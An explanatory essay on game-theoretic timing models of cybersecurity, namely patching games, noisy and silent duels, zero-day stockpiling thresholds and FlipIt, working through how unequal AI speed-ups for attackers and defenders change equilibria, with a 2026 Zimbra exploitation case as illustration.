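# Timing games between cyber attackers and defenders when AI speeds up both sides unequally

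## Timing games and the meaning of speed

A timing game is a mathematical model in which the players' main choice is when to move. Each side already knows roughly what to do, whereas most of game theory is about working that out.

Computer security involves many choices about timing. A defender decides when to install an update, change a password or rebuild a server. An attacker decides when to use a secret flaw and how long to stay hidden afterwards. Waiting saves money but acting early gives more control, and each side's best timing depends on the other's. AI makes some of these moves cheaper or faster, and there is no particular reason to expect it to help both sides equally.

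### A flaw in a mail server

Zimbra Collaboration is a mail and calendar platform that organisations run on their own machines. On 26 June 2026 Zimbra disclosed a flaw that let someone without an account run commands on the server if the owner had installed an optional monitoring component and switched on its notifications. Administrators could apply a temporary mitigation. The permanent fix came on 20 July, in an announcement that CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN867* (2026) reproduces. Zimbra rated the update's security severity "High" and the risk of deploying it "Low".

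On 17 August Poland's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw, according to the security firm Field Effect. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet every day, then searched for compromised servers. It found 155 on 20 August and at least 274 a few days later (Zorz, 2026, *Unpatched Zimbra servers are falling to CVE-2026-73570 attacks*). At least 8,200 servers still ran an older version, though some may not have used the vulnerable configuration. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with the flaw and told them to check for signs of a break-in.

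Here the defender is whoever runs a given server, the attacker is a group nobody has yet identified, and the two contest the server. A fix had been available for four weeks before anyone reported an attack. The safety of a server with the vulnerable component depended largely on when someone installed the fix.

### The life of a vulnerability

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) describes the life of a flaw as a series of states: birth, discovery, disclosure, correction, publicity, scripting and death. Scripting happens when someone automates the exploit so that people with little skill can use it. The first three states must occur in that order, but the rest can follow in almost any order. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* uses a similar list but adds a stage of private exploitation, in which the discoverer or a small group uses the flaw before anyone publishes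 it.

Five events matter most for timing: discovery, disclosure, patch release, installation and exploitation. The first three each happen more or less once for the whole world, while installation and exploitation happen machine by machine. Zimbra's flaw therefore has one patch date and thousands of installation dates, and attackers operate in the time between them.

That gap is not new. Arbaugh and his co-authors traced a 1996 flaw in phf, a web server program. Its discoverer posted the details in February, and instructions for correcting it followed within weeks. The first script to exploit it appeared in June, intrusions rose sharply only in August, and reports of them kept arriving until November 1998. Very short intervals between disclosure and a working script are not new either. In July 1998 an anonymous poster published the details of a flaw in a mail program and a working script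 on the same day, six days after the fix came out.

A flaw counts as a zero-day or an n-day depending on where it stands in this sequence. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines a zero-day vulnerability as one with no publicly released fix. An n-day is a flaw that attackers exploit after its disclosure or its fix. The labels overlap in cases like Zimbra's between 26 June and 20 July, when the flaw was publicly known and had a mitigation but no fix.

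People who measure these intervals start and stop their clocks at different events, and the choice changes the answer a great deal:

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Zimbra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-exploit, from the patch | Patch release, 20 July | First reported exploitation, 17 August | 28 days |
| Time-to-exploit, from disclosure | Vendor's advisory, 26 June | 17 August | 52 days |
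| Time-to-exploit, from the catalogue entry | Publication of the CVE record, 13 August | 17 August | 4 days |
| Remediation time | Patch release | Installation on a given machine | A month and counting for servers without the update in late August |
| Dwell time | Intrusion | Detection | Unknown |

A CVE record is a flaw's numbered entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The date of this one comes from *CVE-2026-73570* (2026), the copy published by INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute. The day counts are differences between dates, and all are upper limits because CERT Polska reported the attacks on 17 August and they may have begun earlier.

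The same attack can therefore be timed at 4, 28 or 52 days, and published figures are ambiguous in the same way. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) counts from the patch and estimates a mean of minus seven days for the security firm Mandiant's 2025 data, meaning that exploitation typically came before the patch. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) counts from publication and reports that 36% of 332 exploited flaws came under attack within a day, a figure that cannot be converted into Mandiant's.

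Dwell time has to be measured separately from remediation time because an attacker already inside a server can remain there after it is patched. This is presumably why CISA asked agencies to look for evidence of compromise as well as to fix the flaw. Mandiant reported a median dwell time for 2025 of 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage cases.

### Strategies, payoffs and equilibria

A strategy is a rule that tells a player when to move in every situation that might arise. "Install every update on the first Tuesday of the month" is a strategy. A payoff is the number a player tries to maximize. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models two sides secretly taking a resource back and forth, and defines a player's payoff as the fraction of time the player controls the resource minus the average cost of the player's moves per unit of time. The defender's payoff is therefore the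 defender's share of control minus α_D × k_D, where α_D is the move rate and k_D is the cost of one move, measured in time of control. If rebuilding a server every ten days (α_D = 0.1) lets a defender hold it 80% of the time, and each rebuild costs the equivalent of one day of control (k_D = 1), the defender's payoff is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The attacker's payoff has the same form, with α_A and k_A.

Here is a much smaller game with invented numbers. A vendor releases a patch on day 0. Each day the attacker holds the server adds 1 to the attacker's payoff and subtracts 1 from the defender's. The defender can rush the installation and finish on day 5, which subtracts 4 from its payoff because of the disruption, or wait for routine maintenance on day 20 with no such loss. The attacker can pass or build an exploit, which takes 2 days and subtracts 6 from its payoff. An attacker who builds the exploit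 holds the server from day 2 until the defender installs the patch, which in this game also removes the intruder. Neither side sees the other's choice.

| | Attacker builds the exploit | Attacker passes |
|---|---|---|
| Defender rushes | Defender −7, attacker −3 | Defender −4, attacker 0 |
| Defender waits | Defender −18, attacker +12 | Defender 0, attacker 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its own alone. No single cell of the table is an equilibrium. If the defender always rushes, the attacker does best to pass, but if the attacker always passes, the defender does best to wait. If the defender always waits, the attacker does best to build the exploit, and the defender then does best to rush. Both sides must therefore randomize. In equilibrium, the defender rushes 80% of the time and the attacker builds the exploit 4 times in 15, or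 about 27%. The exploit then earns the attacker an average of 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 12 = 0, the same as passing, and the defender loses an average of 4.8 whether it rushes or waits.

The defender can do better by committing first. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other responds after seeing it. Suppose the defender credibly announces that it will rush slightly more than 80% of its installations. The exploit then loses money on average, so the attacker passes. The defender pays only for the rushing, which comes to 0.8 × 4, or about 3.2 per flaw instead of 4.8. The saving comes entirely from the attacker knowing and believing the policy. CISA's three-day order was similarly public and binding, but it came after the attacks had started, so it could deter only later ones.

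Several models of AI and security have this leader-and-follower form. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender commits to a capacity for testing and repair, and the attacker observes this and decides how hard to search for a flaw. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), an AI laboratory moves first by choosing how to release a model. That choice sets the abilities of the attacker and defender, who then race through the steps needed to exploit or patch each flaw.

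### Three ways to speed up a game

The speed-up factor s_A is how many times cheaper or faster AI makes a given step for the attacker, and s_D is the same for the defender. Lower cost and greater speed often occur together, but they can affect a game quite differently, as the small patching game shows.

At s_A = 1.2, the cost of an exploit drops from 6 to 5. The defender now has to rush about 87% of installations, up from 80%, to keep the attacker indifferent. Attacks are no more frequent than before, because the attacker's frequency in a mixed equilibrium depends on the defender's payoffs, which have not changed. The defender's average loss stays at 4.8. At s_A = 2, the cost reaches 3, which is exactly what an exploit earns against a rushed installation. Beyond that point, attacking is profitable whatever the defender does, so the defender rushes every time, is attacked every time, and loses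 7. A real exploit also works against thousands of servers at once, which makes its cost per server very low, so many real flaws may already be well past this threshold.

If the cost stays at 6 and AI only shortens exploit preparation, rushing still deters the attacker however large s_A becomes. Even if the two days of preparation shrink to zero, the attacker holds a rushed server for only 5 days and so loses 1. In that case the defender would have to rush more often, about 93% of the time.

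An exploit that is ready more than a day before the patch would break it, and this could happen. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of what the flaw was about, "well before the public patch was available". In life-cycle terms, a rumour had served as a disclosure. No installation policy can stop such an attack, because there is nothing yet to install.

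The remaining possibility is that opportunities arrive more often while the cost and duration of each move stay the same. Suppose five flaws appear each month, each on a different server, and the defender's staff can rush patches onto four of the servers. That is 80%, just enough to hold the attacker's average gain from an exploit to zero. If AI tools double the number of flaws to ten and the staff stays the same size, the share falls to 40%, and each exploit earns the attacker 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 12 = 6 on average. The payoff table has not changed, but the defender loses because a backlog forms when flaws arrive faster than the staff can patch them. The result is the same whoever finds the extra flaws, so defenders who use AI to search their own software can also add to the backlog.

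AI on the defender's side has equally uneven effects. Applying s_D = 4 to the cost of rushing lowers that cost from 4 to 1. The defender still rushes 80% of the time, but attacks fall from 27% of flaws to about 7%. If AI instead brings the rushed installation forward to day 2, the exploit is worthless to the attacker, however little it costs.

Published models mix these changes in different proportions, and a reader has to check the equations to see which one "AI" stands for. In *Defensive Sufficiency*, the attacker buys effort at a fixed price per unit, and each unit adds to the rate of discovery. Halving the price has the same effect as doubling the rate per unit, because either one halves the cost of a given rate of discovery. In the patching game the two changes had very different effects, because the attacker could not get an exploit sooner by spending more. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework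 for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) multiplies the arrival rate of new flaws and the rate of exploitation by the same factor, so "sooner" and "more often" change together. In its example where only the attackers have AI and the factor is 4, exploitation rises more than fourfold.

The effect of AI also depends on which step it speeds up. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the defender's work as finding flaws and then patching them, with the slower step setting the limit. In its numerical example, AI speeds up patching, finding flaws becomes the bottleneck, and the number of exploits goes from finite to unbounded. Using a single s_D for the defender would hide this effect.

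The effect of unequal s_A and s_D on an equilibrium therefore depends on the kind of game and the kind of speed-up, and mathematics can settle most of these cases. Only the record of patches, exploits and intrusions can show whether real attackers and defenders behave as any of the games predict. But that record does not identify causes. For example, Mandiant's negative time-to-exploit comes from 2025, a year when, in Kutscher's judgement, breaches were not yet the direct result of AI.

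## Duels, and when to use a secret exploit

In the patching game, the defender chose between two dates and the attacker made a yes-or-no choice. In a duel, both sides can act at any moment. Waiting makes a player's action more likely to succeed, but gives the other player time to act first.

Mathematicians at the RAND Corporation first studied such games extensively between 1948 and 1952 (Alpern and Howard, 2018, *A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize*). David Blackwell, one of the group, recalled that the subject came up in conversation. Two people, each with a gun and one bullet, walk toward each other without stopping, and each must decide when to shoot. He said the theory took about a day, and that he then had the idea of making the guns silent (reprinted in AYE Conference, *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*). Military versions soon followed,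 including *A Bomber-Fighter Duel* (Bellman and Blackwell, 1949), in which a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacks a bomber that fires back intermittently.

A network intrusion can have the same structure. Suppose an intruder gains access to more of a company's machines each day and plans to encrypt them in one strike. The security team has noticed the intruder, finds more of its backdoors each day, and plans to expel it in one operation. The intruder reaches few machines if it strikes early, and the team misses a backdoor if it acts too soon.

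### When both sides hear every shot

Time runs from 0, when neither side can hit, to 1, when both always hit. An attacker who fires at time t hits with probability A(t), and a defender with probability D(t). A sole survivor scores 1 and the loser scores −1. If both or neither survive, each scores 0.

In a noisy duel, a player who misses loses, because the other player hears the shot, keeps walking and fires at point-blank range. If the attacker fires first, at time t, it wins with probability A(t) and loses otherwise, so its expected score is 2A(t) − 1. If the defender fires first, the attacker's expected score is 1 − 2D(t). The first score rises with time and the second falls, and they are equal when A(t) + D(t) = 1.

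Each player would rather face a shot than take one before that moment, and would rather shoot first after it, so both fire at that moment. Neither can gain by changing plan, because an earlier shot is less accurate and a player who plans a later one has to face the opponent's shot first. The attacker's expected margin, meaning its chance of winning minus its chance of losing, is A(t) − D(t) at the moment of firing. *A Single-Bullet Duel with Uncertain Information Available to the Duelists* (Teraoka, 1979) recovers this classical result as a limiting case of a more general duel.

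If AI makes the attacker s times as fast, then D(t) = t and A(t) = s × t until A(t) reaches 1. Both sides fire when t + s × t = 1, so t = 1/(1 + s), and the attacker's margin is (s − 1)/(s + 1). At s = 3 they fire at 0.25 instead of 0.5, the attacker hits with probability 0.75, and its margin is 0.5. The slower side has to take a poor shot because waiting would help its opponent more.

If AI speeds up both sides, the duel takes place at time 1/(s_A + s_D) and the margin is (s_A − s_D)/(s_A + s_D). The timing depends on the sum of the two speed-ups, while the margin depends only on their ratio. If both sides become three times faster, the duel moves from 0.5 to about 0.17 and the odds stay even.

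### When shots are silent

In a silent duel, a player doesn't know the other has fired unless the shot hits. If each player's accuracy at time t is t, firing at time 0.5 is now a mistake, because an opponent who fires a moment earlier wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time. An opponent can exploit any predictable firing time, so both players must randomize.

The game is symmetric, so every firing time that the players use must have an expected score of zero. One option is to wait until time 1 and then, if still alive, hit for certain. This scores zero only if the opponent's shot hits half the time on average. Another is to fire at a, the earliest moment in the range, before the opponent has fired. That wins with probability a and loses with probability (1 − a) × ½, and the two are equal when a = 1/3. Each side therefore fires at a random time between 1/3 and 1, with probability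 density 1/(4t³). Alpern and Howard note that Karlin published this solution in 1959. Early shots are the most common, and half of all shots come before about 0.45.

The table also includes a calculation for unequal silent duels, using the same accuracies as before (t for the defender, s × t for the attacker). This calculation is not a published theorem, though it agrees with Teraoka's general formulas.

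| Attacker's speed-up, s | Noisy duel: both fire at | Silent duel: earliest shot | Attacker's margin in either duel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.82 |

Making the duel silent brings the first shots forward but leaves the margin unchanged. At s = 3, the attacker is certain to hit from time 1/3 onwards, and it waits until then with probability 1/2. The defender always fires before time 1/3.

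Players also fire earlier when they have more competitors. Alpern and Howard solve a silent contest among n equally skilled marksmen, each with a separate target, in which the longest successful shot wins. If the players share the prize when everyone misses, they start firing once their accuracy reaches 1/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for two players and 1/10 for nine.

### Saving an exploit for the right day

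Someone who holds a zero-day often faces no particular opponent. The exploit already works, so waiting does not improve it, but a better occasion to use it may come. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) treats the choice of when to use it as one actor's decision under uncertainty.

Each year the holder sees the current stakes, meaning how much using the exploit now would be worth, but knows only how likely each level of future stakes is. The exploit's stealth, S, is the chance that it still works next year if the holder uses it now, and its persistence, P, is the same chance if the holder leaves it alone. A gain next year is worth w times the same gain today, where the discount factor w is typically about 0.9.

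The holder's policy is a threshold, T: use the exploit whenever the stakes are at least T. Let u be the chance that this happens in a given year, and G the average gain when it does. The exploit's value V is then

V = u × (G + w × S × V) + (1 − u) × w × P × V

The first term covers years when the holder uses the exploit, and the second covers years when it waits. Solving for V gives

V = u × G / (1 − w × P + u × w × (P − S))

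and the best threshold is the one that makes V largest.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with a die roll that sets each year's stakes at 1 to 6 with equal probability. With P = 0.8 and S = 0.4, a threshold of 4 means using the exploit in half of all years for an average gain of 5, which makes V about 5.43. A threshold of 3 is best, at 5.77, and a threshold of 2 gives 5.75. When they keep stealth at half of persistence and vary both, the best threshold falls from 4 at P = 1.0 to 2 at P = 0.7. At P = 0.4 it is 1, meaning that an exploit that will probably not last the year is worth using whatever the stakes.

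The first equation implies that using the exploit today gains the current stakes but puts discounted value of w × (P − S) × V at risk, so the holder should act whenever the stakes exceed that amount. Stealth and persistence both make an exploit more valuable, but they have opposite effects on timing because stealth reduces the value at risk and persistence increases it. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold for the stakes falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

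The best time to use an exploit also depends on how much the stakes vary. A criminal selling stolen card numbers faces much the same stakes every day and should use an exploit as soon as possible and for as long as possible. Governments face rare events that matter far more than ordinary ones, which justifies setting a higher threshold for using an exploit and waiting longer. Axelrod and Iliev therefore warn defenders that attacks seen in quiet times are a poor guide to what a rival is holding back.

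### Four cases

Three of Axelrod and Iliev's four case studies fit their model. Stuxnet, the worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, relied on four zero-days. Losing any of them could have weakened it, so its persistence was probably low. Its stealth was high, since it went undetected for 17 months, and the stakes were high for the United States and Israel. All three considerations favour early use. In the second case, an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco, which they attribute to Iran, spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed it promptly and was cleaning up within four days. Low stealth would normally favour waiting. They infer that the stakes seemed very high to Iran, which wanted to show that it would respond to Stuxnet.

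The third case is routine Chinese espionage against American companies, which China denies. The stakes on any given day were modest, so the low threshold for using an exploit needs explaining. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that the Chinese army expected its exploits to stop working soon, or expected some targets not to notice them for years.

The fourth case is a trade embargo rather than a cyberattack. In September 2010, during a dispute over a detained trawler captain, China stopped exporting rare earths to Japan. China supplied 97% of the world's rare earth exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could not use the same threat again. The threat had high persistence and very low stealth, so Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved it for higher stakes.

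These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because nobody measured the stakes or the two probabilities beforehand. A reader who knows the outcome can usually find values that fit. The espionage case is the clearest example, since either low persistence or high stealth would explain it.

### When others can find the same flaw

AI that searches code for flaws affects persistence directly. Axelrod and Iliev considered a similar change in 2014, when a growing market for zero-days was drawing more people into the search. More searching makes it more likely that someone else finds a given flaw and sells it to a potential target. Persistence falls, which lowers the threshold, so holders use their exploits sooner. Axelrod and Iliev also expected prices to fall, because supply rises while each exploit becomes less valuable.

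Suppose each year there is a chance r that someone else finds the flaw and gets it fixed, whatever the holder does. Both stealth and persistence are then multiplied by 1 − r. In the equation, this is equivalent to reducing the discount factor from w to w × (1 − r), so rediscovery makes a patient holder behave like an impatient one. The next table is a calculation from the die example, not a result that Axelrod and Iliev published. It assumes that an unused exploit can be lost only through rediscovery and that use halves its chance of surviving.

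| Annual chance of rediscovery | Lowest stakes worth acting on | Share of years with such stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 5% | 4 | One half |
| About 5% to 22% | 3 | Two thirds |
| About 22% to 51% | 2 | Five sixths |
| Above about 51% | 1 | All |

Researchers disagreed about how often others had historically found the same zero-days. Ablon's part of *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) presents RAND's estimates, based on a private collection of zero-days, that others found 5.7% of them per year and that a zero-day lasted 6.9 years on average. CyberScoop reported that others had found 0.87% after 90 days and 40% after 14 years. A steady 5.7% a year would have reached about 56% by then, which suggests that flaws surviving the first few years are harder to find.

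*Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* reports much higher rates, with at least two parties independently discovering 15% to 20% of the vulnerabilities in its dataset within a year. Among Android vulnerabilities, 20% were rediscovered within 90 days, more than twenty times RAND's figure for the same interval. The two datasets probably contain different kinds of flaw. RAND's came from people who had kept them secret and working, which may favour obscure ones.

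For a single flaw, this disagreement hardly affects the decision. Both 5.7% and 20% fall in the second row of the table, so the holder should act on stakes of 3 or more. The disagreement matters much more for an attack that needs several flaws at once. If an attack needs four flaws and each survives independently, the chance that all four last a year is 79% at RAND's rate of 5.7% and 41% at a rate of 20%. In the die example, the holder should wait for stakes of 3 or more at RAND's rate and act immediately at 20%.

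An exploit may also be lost without being rediscovered, because a vendor rewrites the code for unrelated reasons, so total lifespan is the better guide to persistence. Practitioners disputed RAND's estimate of lifespan as well. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, as saying that the average shelf life was "closer to 1 year". If exploits expire at a constant rate, RAND's 6.9 years implies an annual persistence of about 0.87, and Brown's figure implies about 0.37. At 0.87 the attacker should wait for stakes of 3, while at 0.37 the attacker should use the exploit at once.

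All these estimates describe software and searchers from 2016 or earlier, so they cannot provide a rate for 2026. Schneier's account of a developer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw is some evidence about the present, but the agents had a hint, and a single case cannot establish a rate. The model does provide thresholds for judging new measurements. In the die example, annual rediscovery would have to rise from its historical range of 6–20% to more than half before the holder of a single flaw did best by using it immediately. If the stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which is closer to international conflict, the rate would have to exceed about 80%. AI could therefore shorten the life of secret exploits a good deal and still leave governments with reason to hold some back.

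There may be less rediscovery than the growth in searching would suggest, because large programs contain many flaws and extra searchers may mostly find different ones. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study that counted more than 400 serious flaws in Firefox and more than 800 in Chrome over three years, and new versions keep adding others. Searchers who use the same AI model may look in the same places, though, which would have the opposite effect.

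Discoveries can also come in clusters. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) recounts that the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had existed for three years when a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. If each new AI model prompts a similar burst of searching, persistence will drop sharply around each release, and an annual average will understate the pressure on holders to use their exploits beforehand.

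AI can also delay attacks. If it helps defenders notice intrusions, exploits become less stealthy and using one is more likely to expose it, so the holder should wait for higher stakes. Whether defensive AI brings attacks forward or delays them therefore depends on whether it is better at finding flaws or at catching intruders.

### More than one shot

The duels above simplify practice by giving each player one bullet and ending the game at a hit. Later work relaxed the one-bullet limit. Teraoka lists solutions for noisy and silent duels with any number of bullets, and *Silent-Noisy Duel with Uncertain Existence of the Shot* (Teraoka, 1981) models players who are unsure whether a bullet exists, which resembles facing a rival with a secret stockpile.

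The choice of moment matters less when players have enough bullets. Shapley (1949), in *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing*, proved that players in certain duels need not randomize if they can vary their rate of fire continuously. In *Stochastic Duels*, both sides have unlimited ammunition and fire at random intervals until one kills the other, so the outcome depends on their rates of fire and the chance that each round kills. If both sides score hits at constant average rates and the attacker's rate is s times the defender's, the attacker wins with probability s/(s + 1). Its margin is (s − 1)/(s + 1), the same as in the one-bullet duels. In these examples, limiting each side to one shot changes the advice about when to fire but not the advantage of being faster.

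A large stockpile also changes the decision to use an exploit. The earlier threshold was based on the value of an exploit that the holder could not replace. If the holder can always buy or build another at cost k, using the exploit puts only k at risk, so the holder should act when the stakes exceed w × (P − S) × k. In the die example with P = 1, S = 0.5 and a replacement cost of 2, this threshold is 0.9. That is below the lowest possible stakes, so the holder should use the exploit every year, even though nobody else would ever have found it. AI that lowers the replacement cost enough can therefore end the waiting even if rediscovery does not become more likely.

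The other limit, which is harder to remove, is that neither a duel nor a one-sided decision about a stockpile describes a system that the attacker and defender repeatedly take back from each other. For example, a company that finds an intruder rebuilds its servers, and the intruder can come back. FlipIt models this situation.

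## FlipIt with equal and unequal cost cuts

In FlipIt, each player has a button and a light. Pressing the button gives a player control of the resource, whoever held it before. The light flashes if the press changed who holds it. If the player already had control, the press is wasted. Every press has a cost, and because neither player can see the other's panel, pressing is the only way to find out who holds the resource. In van Dijk and colleagues' example, a press costs as much as one second of control is worth, so a player's score is the number of seconds held minus the number of presses. The defender starts in control, play never ends, and two presses at the same instant cancel out.

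The resource can be a server, a password or a company's whole network. For a server, the defender's move is to rebuild it from a clean copy, which takes staff time and loses work. The attacker's move is to break in, perhaps by tricking an employee into opening an infected attachment.

FlipIt is a simplified game in which a move always works, takes no time and costs the same however often a player makes it, and a rebuilt server is as easy to break into as before. It therefore suits stolen passwords, or attackers with many ways in, better than a single flaw like Zimbra's, where one patch closes the route for good. Van Dijk and colleagues sketch a richer version in which each side has a low-cost move and a high-cost one. For example, patching a machine undoes an attack that used a published exploit, but only reinstalling the software removes an attacker who used a zero-day.

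### Moving at regular intervals

The simplest strategy is periodic, meaning that a player moves at fixed intervals from a randomly chosen starting point. The random start matters because an opponent who knew the exact times could move just after each one and hold the resource almost all the time.

Suppose the defender is the faster side, and consider one interval between two rebuilds, which lasts 1/α_D. The attacker breaks in at most once during that interval, and the chance that it does so at all is α_A/α_D. The break-in is equally likely to come at any point, so on average the attacker keeps the server for half the interval. Its control share is therefore α_A/(2α_D), and the payoffs are

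Defender: 1 − α_A/(2α_D) − k_D × α_D

Attacker: α_A/(2α_D) − k_A × α_A

If the defender rebuilds every 10 days and the attacker breaks in every 25 days, the attacker's share is 0.04/(2 × 0.1) = 0.2. If the attacker is faster, the defender's share is α_D/(2α_A) by the same reasoning. In both cases, the slower side holds the resource at most half the time.

### The equilibrium

The attacker's payoff equals α_A × (1/(2α_D) − k_A), so each break-in earns half the time between rebuilds and costs k_A. The attacker gains by breaking in more often if half an interval is worth more than k_A, and should stay away if it is worth less. A slower attacker will keep playing at a steady rate only if the two are equal, which requires α_D = 1/(2k_A).

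Rebuilding slightly more often shortens the attacker's stays, which gains the defender α_A/(2α_D²) in control per unit increase in the rebuild rate. The defender raises the rate until this gain equals k_D. Substituting α_D = 1/(2k_A) gives α_A = k_D/(2k_A²).

These two rates are the Nash equilibrium in van Dijk and colleagues' Theorem 1 when k_D is below k_A. If k_A is below k_D, the roles swap, so α_A = 1/(2k_D) and α_D = k_A/(2k_D²). If both sides have the same cost k, both move at the rate 1/(2k).

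With move costs of k_D = 1 and k_A = 2 days of control, the defender rebuilds every 4 days and the attacker breaks in every 8 days. Each break-in gives the attacker an average of 2 days on the server, which equals its cost, so the attacker's payoff is zero. The defender holds the server 75% of the time and spends 25% of the server's value on rebuilding, for a payoff of 0.5.

The side with the higher cost per move always ends up with a payoff of zero, because its opponent moves just often enough that each higher-cost move earns only what it costs. The other side's payoff is 1 minus the ratio of the lower cost to the higher one. Even when the attacker's payoff is zero, the attacks still do harm, since the defender in this example loses the server for a quarter of the time.

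The defender could drive the attacker away by rebuilding slightly faster, every three and a half days, because breaking in would then lose money. But a defender who expects no attacks has no reason to keep paying for rebuilds, and once it stops, the attacker comes back. Driving the attacker away is therefore not an equilibrium when the two sides choose their rates without seeing each other's choice, although a defender who can announce a schedule and stick to it has better options.

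Researchers still start from this equilibrium. *BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) adds a third player, an insider who steals or leaks part of what the defender holds. Without the insider, the players move at the rates in Theorem 1. If an insider carelessly leaks a fifth of the resource, the defender earns a positive payoff only when the attacker's moves cost more than 1.25 times as much as the defender's.

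### Why regular moves beat irregular ones

A defender could also vary the time between rebuilds. In a renewal strategy, a player draws each waiting time independently from the same probability distribution. Van Dijk and colleagues proved in their Theorem 4 that a periodic strategy does better than any other renewal strategy with the same average rate if the opponent also plays a renewal or periodic strategy and neither side learns anything during the game.

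The reason is that the resource belongs to whoever moved last, so a player wants the time since its own last move to be short as much of the time as possible. Irregular waiting produces some short gaps and some long ones, and a randomly chosen moment is more likely to fall in a long gap because long gaps take up more time. The average time since the last move is 2 days if a player moves exactly every 4 days, but 4 days if it moves completely at random once every 4 days on average.

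The proof shows that for a player who moves at rate α, the probability density of the time since its last move is at most α. With a periodic strategy, the density is α at every time from zero to 1/α and zero after that, so the player's last move is as recent as the rate allows.

In the example above, the defender moves twice as often as the attacker and holds the server 75% of the time. If it kept the same rate but moved completely at random, its share would fall to about 57%, by the formula in Theorem 6. If both sides moved at equal rates, switching to random moves would lower the defender's share from 50% to about 37%.

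The advantage of periodic play depends on the attacker not seeing when each rebuild happens, because an attacker who can see this can predict the next one. It also depends on how the players value the future. Merlevede, Grossklags and colleagues (2019) assumed in *Exponential Discounting in Security Games of Timing* that gains and costs count for less the further in the future they are, and found that periodic play is then not necessarily optimal. The more general model in *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security Games of Timing* (2023) leads to the same conclusion.

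### Equal cost cuts

Suppose AI divides the cost of each side's moves by s_D and s_A. The formulas in this part are calculations from Theorem 1, not published theorems. Let c = k_D/k_A, the cost of a defender's move relative to an attacker's. Putting the equilibrium rates into the formulas for control gives

Attacker's share = c/2 if c is below 1

Attacker's share = 1 − 1/(2c) if c is above 1

Both formulas give one half when c = 1. AI changes c to c × s_A/s_D, so only the ratio of the two speed-ups affects who holds the resource. Similarly, in the duels the margin depended on the ratio of the two speeds, and the timing depended on their sum.

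With k_D = 1 and k_A = 2, c is 0.5 and the attacker holds the server a quarter of the time. If AI cuts both sides' move costs to a tenth, neither number changes, but the defender rebuilds about every 10 hours instead of every 4 days, and the attacker breaks in about every 19 hours instead of every 8 days.

The equal cut also leaves each side's spending unchanged, because each makes ten times as many moves at a tenth of the price. In this equilibrium each side spends c/2 when c is below 1 and 1/(2c) when it is above 1. Spending is highest when the two sides' costs are equal, and each then holds the resource half the time and spends everything it gains.

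This neutrality also holds when players move irregularly or react to what they learn, because the move costs are the only quantities in the game that set a time scale. If both costs are ten times smaller, the players can do exactly what they did before at ten times the speed, with the same shares and the same spending.

An equal cost cut can do more than speed up the game if something else in the situation has a time scale that AI does not shorten. Suppose a server will be retired soon, and all the control it has left to offer is worth 100 days at today's value. A break-in that costs the equivalent of 150 days is never worthwhile, so nobody attacks and the defender never needs to rebuild. After a tenfold cut for both sides, a break-in costs 15 days and is worth trying, so the equal cut starts a contest. Discounting matters for the same reason. *Generalized Hyperbolic Discounting in Security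 Games of Timing* finds that the equilibrium conditions match those of the original game as long as the resource's discounted value keeps adding up without limit. With steeper discounting the total is finite, and there can be equilibria in which neither side moves. An attack that takes a fixed time to carry out also sets a time scale.

The same share of time in control may not mean the same harm. After the tenfold cut, each break-in gives the attacker an average of about 5 hours on the server instead of 2 days, but break-ins are ten times as frequent. An attacker who wants to watch a company's mail for weeks is worse off, but one who needs only ten minutes to copy a customer database gets ten times as many chances. The second copy is probably worth much less than the first, though. FlipIt measures only time in control, so it doesn't distinguish between these attackers.

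### Unequal cost cuts

The results are very different when AI helps one side more than the other. The table, also calculated from Theorem 1, shows several combinations of cost cuts, all starting from k_D = 1 and k_A = 2.

| Defender's speed-up, s_D | Attacker's speed-up, s_A | c | Defender rebuilds every | Attacker breaks in every | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 days | 8 days | 0.25 |
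| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 days | 0.8 days | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.1 | 2 days | 20 days | 0.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 days | 1 day | 0.80 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 10 days | 2 days | 0.90 |

In the fourth row, AI halves the defender's cost per move and cuts the attacker's to a tenth. The defender rebuilds more often than before AI, yet its share of control falls from 75% to 20%. Its payoff falls from 0.5 to zero, and the attacker's rises from zero to 0.6.

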